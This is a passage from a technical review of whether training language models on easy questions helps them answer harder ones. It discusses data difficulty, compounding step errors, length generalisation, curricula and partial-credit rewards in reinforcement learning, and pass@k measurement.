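The training method differs too. Putting examples in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and a dozen QLoRA updates can't damage them much. Kordi and colleagues used full fine-tuning, with roughly 50 to 750 updates depending on the dataset, which can make a model worse. When they fine-tuned on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, every model fell significantly below its zero-shot score, probably because copying someone else's reasoning made it lose some of its own. They therefore replaced the supplied solutions with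 correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* provides more evidence that the training method matters. It compares several ways of training Qwen models on the same 802 easier problems. All except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on harder problems, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved it most.

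Kordi and colleagues changed both the starting model and the training method, so their data can't separate the effects of the two. A simple experiment that would help is to give their instructed models ten questions from the easiest bin as examples in the prompt, then test them on the hardest bin. If scores still fell, full fine-tuning couldn't be the cause. If they stayed level, fine-tuning probably caused the original drop, and the models probably didn't improve because they were already good at answering questions.

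### The amount of training data

Liu and colleagues explain the conflicting findings differently, suggesting that the best difficulty depends on how many questions there are to train on. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the easiest, middle or hardest third of three datasets, measuring difficulty by the length of the worked solution. On one mathematics dataset, the middle third was best, with 68.3% on a standard test compared with 61.1% for the easy third and 61.7% for the hard third. On another, the easy third was best, with 71.7%. On a science dataset, the easy and middle thirds both gave about 53%, and the hard third gave only 41.2%.

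Removing the longest tenth of the solutions helped when the training dataset was small and hurt when it was large, while removing the shortest tenth helped only when it was large. The best level of difficulty was higher for larger datasets and for stronger models.

Their explanation starts from the ways in which a model can fail on a test. Let $\hat R$ be the model's average loss on the questions it trained on, $R_{\text{train}}$ its expected loss on new questions of the same difficulty, and $R_{\text{test}}$ its expected loss on the test questions. Then

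$$R_{\text{test}}=\hat R+(R_{\text{train}}-\hat R)+(R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}}).$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which is large when the training questions are hard and there are too few of them to learn from properly. The second is the extrapolation gap, which is large when the training questions are much easier than the test questions. More data reduces the generalisation gap most clearly, which makes it practical to train on harder questions. In the arithmetic experiment, when data was scarce, training on very hard problems made the model worse at every level of difficulty, even though it had fitted those problems.

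This is a good explanation of why advice about fine-tuning data varies so much, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between the two earlier studies. Hase and colleagues used at most a few hundred training questions and Kordi and colleagues at most about 1,200, while the clearest arithmetic results come from training on 5,000 and 10,000 questions. With so little data, training on easy questions should have worked well in both studies.

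### The case for hard questions

Some researchers conclude that hard questions are better to train on. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) make the strongest claim in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They had each model attempt every training question several times, ranked the questions by success rate, and trained the model on only a tenth of them, using reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The table gives the gains on GSM8K in percentage points.

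| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

A model soon answers easy questions correctly on every attempt, and it learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. Qwen3-4B's attempts at the easiest questions included both right and wrong answers in only 3.7% of training steps, compared with 34.1% for the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker to begin with, so it could learn even from the easiest questions, and difficulty made little difference.

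The table supports a more modest conclusion than the paper's title. Training on questions a model can already answer is a waste, but for every model, training on a random tenth of the questions came within about 5 points of training on the hardest tenth. The gains also seem a little too large. If Qwen3-14B improved by 39 points, it must have started at or below 61% on grade-school arithmetic, which seems low for a model of its size from 2025. Part of the gain may have come from learning to give answers in the form the grader expected.

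These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues because they come from a different comparison. The "hard" questions were the hardest tenth of a grade-school dataset, and the test was an ordinary sample from the same dataset. Pikus and colleagues also ran one test on much harder questions, 15 from the AIME mathematics competition, giving Qwen3-4B eight attempts at each. It solved 5 (33.3%) before training, 6 (40%) after training on the hardest tenth and 4 (26.7%) after training on the medium tenth. Each kind of training changed the score by only one question, which is too little to support a claim about generalisation.

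Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, also favour hard training data, but for a different purpose. They wrote pairs of questions in which the harder one contains the easier one. For example, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the probability that a model gets the easy question right given that it got the hard one right:

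$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the chances of answering the easy and the hard question of pair $i$ correctly.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share of hard ones. Consistency generally rose with that share, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems gave higher consistency than hard problems alone. Consistency matters for reliability, but it is a poor measure of performance on hard questions. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each easy question correctly, its consistency score is 70% whether it solves most of the hard questions or hardly any.

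### The case for a mixture

Training on hard questions alone often does worse than training on a mixture. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) compares models trained on questions of one difficulty level with models trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions of all difficulties. It uses GPT-3.5-Turbo for competition mathematics and GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model for chess puzzles. Results were best when the training and test questions were about equally hard. In both mathematics datasets, models trained on the harder questions generalised much worse than those trained on the mixture.

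Easy questions can also be necessary for learning from harder ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning did well on problems more complex than any in training, as long as the training set included simple examples. Without them, the model failed completely on the hard problems. It also failed when the training set had only very simple examples. A model needs some problems it can solve early on, to get its first rewards, and then harder ones to practise on. The hardest tenth of questions in Pikus and colleagues' study met the first condition because the models sometimes solved even those.

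Training on hard examples can also lower accuracy on other datasets. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, on hard pictures from ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 7 points, but accuracy on ImageNet-R, a different test set, fell by 14. Fine-tuning on pictures of medium difficulty gave a good gain on ImageNet without that loss. Recognising objects is very different from answering research questions, but fine-tuning only on hard material seems to carry a similar risk in both.

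A developer who can't run all these comparisons can reasonably default to a broad mixture of questions, excluding those the model already answers reliably. Finer distinctions in difficulty may matter less. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two similar ways of labelling difficulty for reinforcement learning. Filtering with one removed about 5% of the usable training signal, and filtering with the other removed 27.6%. Over five runs with each method, the resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one point, but the experiment was too small to show that the methods were equivalent.

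### Easy questions with a strong teacher

The closest thing to a repeat of the optimistic result on reasoning models comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a version in which the student writes its own solution and the teacher rates every token. If the teacher gives a token probability $p_T$ and the student gives it $p_S$, the token's advantage is

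$$\log p_T-\log p_S.$$

Training makes a token more likely when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely when the teacher assigns it a lower one. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the problem.

Li and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by whether a teacher model solved them in all four of its attempts or in none. They trained student models on 25,000 problems of either kind or on a random sample of the same size. All three sets led to almost the same average accuracy on six tests, which included recent AIME competitions and olympiad problems. Training on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier than those in most of the tests, produced more than 80% of the gain from the random sample, as did training on the hardest part of another dataset.

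Filtering by the student's own ability made little difference either. For one pair of models, average accuracy was 41.4% whether the student trained on all the problems, only those it always failed, or only those it always solved. Dropping only the problems it had already mastered raised accuracy to 42.0%, and a second pair gained 0.4 points in the same way, but improvements this small could be due to chance.

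Difficulty matters so little here because the student learns from how the teacher would continue a line of reasoning, which the teacher can provide on a simple problem or on one it will eventually get wrong. The choice of teacher had a much larger effect. A teacher built from the same base model as the student passed on nearly all its ability, while a stronger teacher built from a different base model produced a weaker student.

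The result fits the idea that training on easy questions can help a model answer hard ones when the model or its teacher already has the ability to do so. This is useful to a company that wants a small, cheap model to reason like its best one. But the company can't train its best model this way, because that model has no stronger teacher.

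## What happens when a harder question needs more steps than any in training?

A model can fail on a longer problem because it makes a mistake in one step of the right procedure, or because it has learned only a shortcut that gives the same answers as that procedure on short problems. Making each step more reliable helps with the first kind of failure but may not help with the second.

### How errors compound

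Because the chances for independent steps multiply, as noted earlier, $n$ steps that are each right with probability $p$ all succeed with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
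| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of completing the whole chain falls to $s$ at a length of $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps, but it makes the chain a model can complete about ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks that models can finish grows quickly.

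If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat this as only a baseline, because errors can depend on one another and models can repair them. Dependence sometimes raises the success rate on whole problems. For example, if a model gets every step right on 99 problems in 100 and every step wrong on the other, it is right 99% of the time both per step and on whole problems, however long they are.

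To show the value of repair, they describe a run that can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without repair, the chance that the run is clean after 100 steps is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. If the model has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, that chance rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a model that catches its mistakes can do much better than $p^n$ suggests.

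### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If the error rate were constant, that would mean an accuracy of about 95% per step, but the first step was nearly perfect, so accuracy must have fallen during the run.

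To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context reduces accuracy somewhat by itself. Adding errors reduced it further. In models with more than 200 billion weights, the effect of length almost disappeared, but the effect of earlier errors, which they call self-conditioning, remained. It may occur because pretraining rewards likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

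When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their old mistakes didn't cause new ones. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. But the experiment counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct, so it doesn't show that the models repaired the total.

A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without written reasoning and number its answers. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one answer, at about step 100, by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

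The model did get worse with time at another part of the same task, recognising records it had already seen. Its chance of making a first error of this kind rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards, so a single value of $p$ can't describe even this simple task.

Errors also carry forward in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on long data analyses. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's, and the largest group consisted of turns that were correct in themselves but built on a wrong earlier result.

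Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. But a sample of failed runs leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered, so these figures can't measure how often repair works.

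### Fitting short sums without learning to add

Length generalisation is performance on problems longer than any in training, and addition is a standard test of it. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary addition is harder to extend to longer numbers than addition with the digits reversed. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. A model that writes from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes anything, and longer numbers have more carries. With the digits reversed, each new digit depends only on two input digits and one carry.

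A network can get short sums right without learning this procedure. Two random digits add up to exactly 9 one time in ten, and only then can a carry from further right pass through them. A network that looks three places to the right can therefore work out the carry in 99.9% of cases. It would fit random training sums almost perfectly and still have no reliable way to add 99,999 and 1. Another network might learn how to line up the digits in the first 16 places without learning how to line up the 17th. If the training sums are short and random, almost nothing in them favours the full procedure over these shortcuts.

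In practice, networks often fail gradually as problems get longer. A network trained to add numbers of a certain length can sometimes add numbers one digit longer. Lee and colleagues used this to extend a network's range by training it on its own answers to slightly longer problems.

*Faith and Fate* (2023) examined whether models use shortcuts to solve problems that combine several smaller computations. Parts of the required computation had appeared in training more often for test questions the models got right than for those they got wrong. This suggested that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning generally. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a model that had learned the real procedure imperfectly would probably also do better on the parts it had practised most.

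### More computation for longer problems

A standard language model does a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) avoided this limit by using recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They trained the networks on small problems, such as small mazes, and the networks solved larger ones when run for more iterations. Too many iterations could make a correct answer wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by giving the network the original puzzle again at every iteration and by changing the training so that the network relied less on the number of iterations. All of these networks were small, and each was trained on a single kind of puzzle.

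Written reasoning gives an ordinary language model a similar ability. Each extra token is another pass through the network, and the text stores intermediate results. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and found the largest number of values they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of weights could not get beyond about six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. But the task is easier than many long problems because a model can add the numbers in any order.

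Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, chose a calculation in which the order does matter. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a short fingerprint by updating four large numbers over 64 rounds. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, but the model had to call it 196 times in the right order and carry the numbers from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, $p^n$ predicts success 14% of the time. With the main provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer. The researchers had aborted some of these during development, so the true success rate is unclear, but it is probably well below 62%.

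The errors were not all random slips either. Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds, 40 to 47.

Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history instead protected non-reasoning models from their own mistakes. Their task required the model to carry forward only a running total, whereas MD5 requires it to keep track of four numbers and its place in a long loop. The software also mattered, since Pai and Xian found that moving the same reasoning into an ordinary message didn't restore success.

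Models don't always reason for as long as they could. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra material in the context made models reason for less time and check their work less often. Telling the model to check everything again recovered some of the lost accuracy, but this instruction worked better without the extra material.

### Turning one hard question into several easy ones

In least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model first lists simpler questions that lead up to the original one. It then answers them in order, and each prompt includes the earlier questions and answers. Suppose a school has 9 classes of 28 pupils, each pupil needs 3 pencils, and pencils come in boxes of 12. The model first works out the number of pupils (252), then the number of pencils (756) and finally the number of boxes (63). Each of these questions takes only one step, even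 though the whole problem may have more steps than any in training.

This makes it possible to check or repeat each part separately, though $p^n$ still applies because every part has to be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi. Models that had to write out the whole solution had reliably solved the puzzle only up to five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues used 20, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and asked the model for a single move in each call. The prompt contained the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

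Their system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing answer, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p=0.999$ and $k=3$, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning, completed the whole puzzle without an error.

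Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and the errors are reasonably independent. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the success rate to 23%. More votes could therefore fail to correct a systematic error, such as skipping the same eight rounds of MD5.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Many questions lack these advantages. If a proof depends on one unexpected idea, finding that idea may be as hard as the original question, so splitting the question into smaller ones doesn't help much. The parts of a question can also affect one another. The cheapest flight may require an extra hotel night, so a model that chooses the flight first can go over the budget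 for the whole trip.

Sometimes a model can't judge an intermediate step until much later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices within long tasks where the evidence for the better option appeared only in later work. The later that evidence appeared, the less accurate the models were. Raising the reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. The models reasoned longest about the choices they got wrong most often, but the extra reasoning didn't help much.

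### The same procedure in another form

A question can also require a familiar procedure but present it in an unfamiliar way. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* compares this kind of change with an increase in length. Its main task is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps when some can happen at once. To buy headphones, for example, a person spends 15 minutes finding out what is available, then 15 minutes reading reviews while a 10-minute video review plays, then 1 minute adding a pair to the cart and 3 minutes entering card details. The shortest time is 34 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

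The researchers wrote each problem in three forms: ordinary language, a graph listing which step comes before which, and Python code. All three share the same underlying structure and solution method. They trained models on 1,364 problems in one form and tested them on 225 problems in each of the three. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and had between 1 and 8 billion weights.

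Training on graphs or code gave good results on problems in the same form but did not reliably help with problems in ordinary language, whichever of the four training methods the researchers used. On the headphones problem, a model trained only on graphs added up all the times and answered 44 minutes.

Longer problems in the same form were much less of an obstacle than a change of form. In the easy-to-hard comparison, models trained on the 802 problems with a combined total of 14 or fewer steps and ordering constraints. Accuracy still fell as complexity rose, but most training methods clearly helped on the harder problems, whereas transfer between forms was often close to zero or negative. The models got this benefit from fewer training problems than in the main experiment, so a lack of data doesn't explain the poor transfer between forms.

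Training on graphs can still help a model once it has some practice with ordinary language. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 78.2% on the ordinary-language problems after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. In the opposite order it reached only 43.1%, down from 53.8% after the 40 steps on ordinary language, so the graph training seems to have undone some of what it had learned.

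The researchers left out larger models because they already did reasonably well on the planning task without further training. The poor transfer may therefore be partly a weakness of small models, and the study can't show whether larger ones have the same trouble with procedures new to them.

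## Does raising the difficulty gradually help when answers can be checked?

Raising the difficulty gradually often helps, but the choice of questions seems to matter more than their order. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly, but training on easier questions can help it start to get such questions right. Some of the successful experiments used a curriculum, a training schedule in which the difficulty rises over time, while others mixed easy and hard questions together.

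### Why training stalls when every attempt fails

For a question $x$ with $G$ attempts $y_1,\dots,y_G$, the rewards push the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage described earlier, $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $y_i$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The update depends on how the attempts differ in reward, so it is zero if all of them fail or all succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the questions just beyond a model's ability are the ones it most needs to learn from and also the ones most likely to give no signal.

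With 16 attempts and a chance $p$ of success on each, a question produces both right and wrong answers with probability $1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$.

| Chance of success per attempt | Share of questions that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56% |

If a model attempts each question 16 times, a question it has a 5% chance of answering correctly gives a useful training signal about 56% of the time. That is about 350 times as often as a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance, which would need about 8,200 attempts to give a signal equally often.

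Developers often just remove the questions that give no training signal. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, kept a training question only if the model got between 1 and 15 of 16 attempts right. The smaller models failed all 16 attempts on the graph problems, so the researchers used only models with 7 or 8 billion weights for those problems. This saves computation, but a model trained this way never practises on the questions it could not answer at the start.

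### Mixing in easier questions

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a puzzle that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, which has a central point and ten branches, each ten points long. The prompt lists which points are connected and names the end of one branch, and the model has to give the path from the centre to that end. It can do this by following each branch to its end and going back if the branch was the wrong one.

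Four training methods failed completely. One was plain reinforcement learning, which had no rewards to work with. The other three were meant to get more out of rare rewards:

- VinePPO rates each step of the reasoning by how much it changes the success rate when the model continues from that point. Since no continuation ever succeeded, the rate was zero before and after every step.
- Progress rewards use a second model to make the continuations. With helpers that could already solve many of the hard graphs, about half of the steps or more got a non-zero rating. But the trained model's answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters, perhaps because the helper worked too differently from the model in training.
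- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards a model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. When nearly every attempt fails, this method produces very large negative updates, and training became unstable.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of length three, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time, so faulty code probably didn't cause the failures.

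Plain reinforcement learning did succeed on the large graphs when half of the training questions were graphs with five branches of length five. Prakash and Buvanesh found that a model trained on this mixture solved around 85% of the ten-by-ten graphs, while a model trained only on the five-by-five graphs solved around 65% of them. The second result suggests that a model learning the smaller graphs starts to solve some of the larger ones, which presumably then give a training signal too.

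Graphs that were easier in only one respect did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which does not help when there are ten branches. When they had five branches of length two, the model could read the answer directly off the list of connections, so it never learned to go back from a wrong branch. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the questions.

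In a subject like mathematics, it would be hard to predict which easy questions teach the right skill. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal shares, the model learned to solve all of them, including the hardest. They therefore recommend adding questions of every available difficulty. The advice is sensible, but it comes from one small model and one puzzle, and the model must still be able to answer some of the questions from the start.

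### Giving partial credit first

A developer can also make a hard question easier by changing how the checker grades it. Sun, Cao and colleagues did this in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) with programming puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

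Training with the usual all-or-nothing reward achieved nothing. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct. A program can probably pass many tests without using the right approach. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test in which the pattern is absent.

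Sun and colleagues took the model trained on partial credit and went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test puzzles. They call this sudden rise grokking, after a similar effect in small networks. A flat training curve therefore doesn't always show that a question is out of reach, which makes it harder to decide when to stop an expensive run.

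Another experiment in the same paper replaced partial credit with a curriculum of related puzzles. The model trained first on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. It learned the target puzzles almost perfectly after the first family, which involved matching patterns of colours. It made little progress on them after the second, which treated the colours as binary digits and asked whether the number was large enough. As with the graphs, an intermediate question has to train the skill that the hard question needs.

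Partial credit also failed to produce a fully correct program on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then stopped. The method requires a way to measure progress. Test cases do this easily for programs, but a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem usually does not show how close the reasoning was to being correct.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using basic problems, and then tested it on new basic problems and harder ones. It solved 70–85% of the new basic problems, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and under 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had met only separately, such as a moving box and gravity. But it solved almost none that required a new kind of solution, such as finding a starting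 position from which the ball repeats its path exactly.

### Making problems longer in stages

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built hard questions by chaining together easy grade-school problems from GSM8K, so that the answer to each one supplies a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter earns \$12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which gives 10. A wallet then costs ten times that answer, and after using her savings and some gifts, the buyer still needs \$5. Somebody then writes a five-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. Only the last number is checked, and nobody has to write new questions.

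Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three comparison runs each used the same amount of computation but trained only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of all five lengths. The table gives percentage accuracy on new chains.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
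|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Rising length | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The rising schedule was clearly the best for every chain of two or more problems. Each stage also improved accuracy on chains longer than any the model had trained on so far. For example, training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. The final model solved only 2–4% of chains of six to eight problems.

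The training also helped somewhat with ordinary competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2% on MATH-500 and from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 66.2% and 6.9% after standard training on single problems. Motwani and colleagues emphasise that the AIME score doubled, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two extra problems. Outside mathematics, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles but fell slightly on a set of geometry problems.

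They also give a theoretical reason for lengthening problems in stages. Suppose a model solves each part of a ten-part problem half of the time, given that everything before it was right. Only about 1 attempt in 1,000 then gets all ten parts right and earns a reward. If earlier stages have raised the success rate on each of the first nine parts to 95%, the model gets through those nine 63% of the time, and about 32% of attempts earn a reward. In their mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for each useful update grows exponentially with problem length if training starts at the full length, but only linearly if training proceeds in stages. The proof assumes that each length uses separate weights and that the model doesn't forget earlier stages. Real networks share weights across lengths, so the theory explains the general effect better than it predicts the size of any gain.

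### Does the order matter?

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* varies only the order of the training questions, keeping their range and the number of updates the same. It compares random sampling with four schedules, two that go from easy to hard and two that go from hard to easy. One task used arithmetic word problems with 1 to 5 steps in training and 6 to 18 in the test.

Order made no consistent difference. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B after reinforcement learning:

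| Steps in the problem | No training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (hardest in training) | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% | 86% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 73% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 11 to 18 | 3% | 27% | 28% |

Results were similar for the other models, tasks and schedules. The training method mattered far more. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on problems harder than those in training, whereas supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions helped less and sometimes made models less accurate. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the problem structures in its training data, while reinforcement learning encourages it to search for a solution.

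The apparent conflict between this result and the successes with graphs and chains mostly disappears once the choice of questions is separated from their order. Prakash and Buvanesh added questions of intermediate difficulty to a set that had given no signal, and presented the whole set in random order. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* reordered a set that gave a signal from the beginning. Llama 3.2 1B could already solve 39% of the hardest training problems in the table, and at that rate 16 attempts at a question give a signal more than 99.9% of the time. In another of the study's arithmetic tasks, the model initially solved only 4% of the hardest training problems, but 16 attempts at each would still give a signal on up to about half of them.

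A random mixture can also behave much like a curriculum. Questions that are too hard have no effect at first and start to contribute once the model has learned enough from the others. Sorting the questions would then avoid wasted early attempts, which could make training faster without changing the final result. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* would not have detected this speedup, because it fixed the number of updates and compared final scores. It also did not test schedules that adapt to the model's progress.

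The random mixture in *H1* doesn't fit this explanation. It contained the same five lengths as the successful curriculum, and the model could already solve some chains of every length. Yet training on it cut accuracy on chains of two from 35% to 13%, even though about a fifth of its questions were chains of two. The drop looks more like the result of a training run that went wrong than the normal effect of a random order, but order could also matter when a model has to learn to carry results across a long solution. Repeating the mixture with several random seeds and different settings would help decide between these explanations.

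Developers probably gain more from finding questions of the right difficulty than from ordering them from easy to hard. If a model answers some questions correctly at every difficulty level, random sampling is a reasonable default. If it answers none correctly at the target level, it needs related questions of intermediate difficulty or a checker that gives partial credit.

### Does the training add abilities or only reliability?

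When reinforcement learning raises a model's score on hard questions, it may only have made the model more consistent on questions it could already solve occasionally. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability $p$, the model solves it within $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

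Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 15.5%. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the model's chance of solving the first question in one attempt to 90% and reduces its chance on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

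In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In all three areas, the trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each question, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

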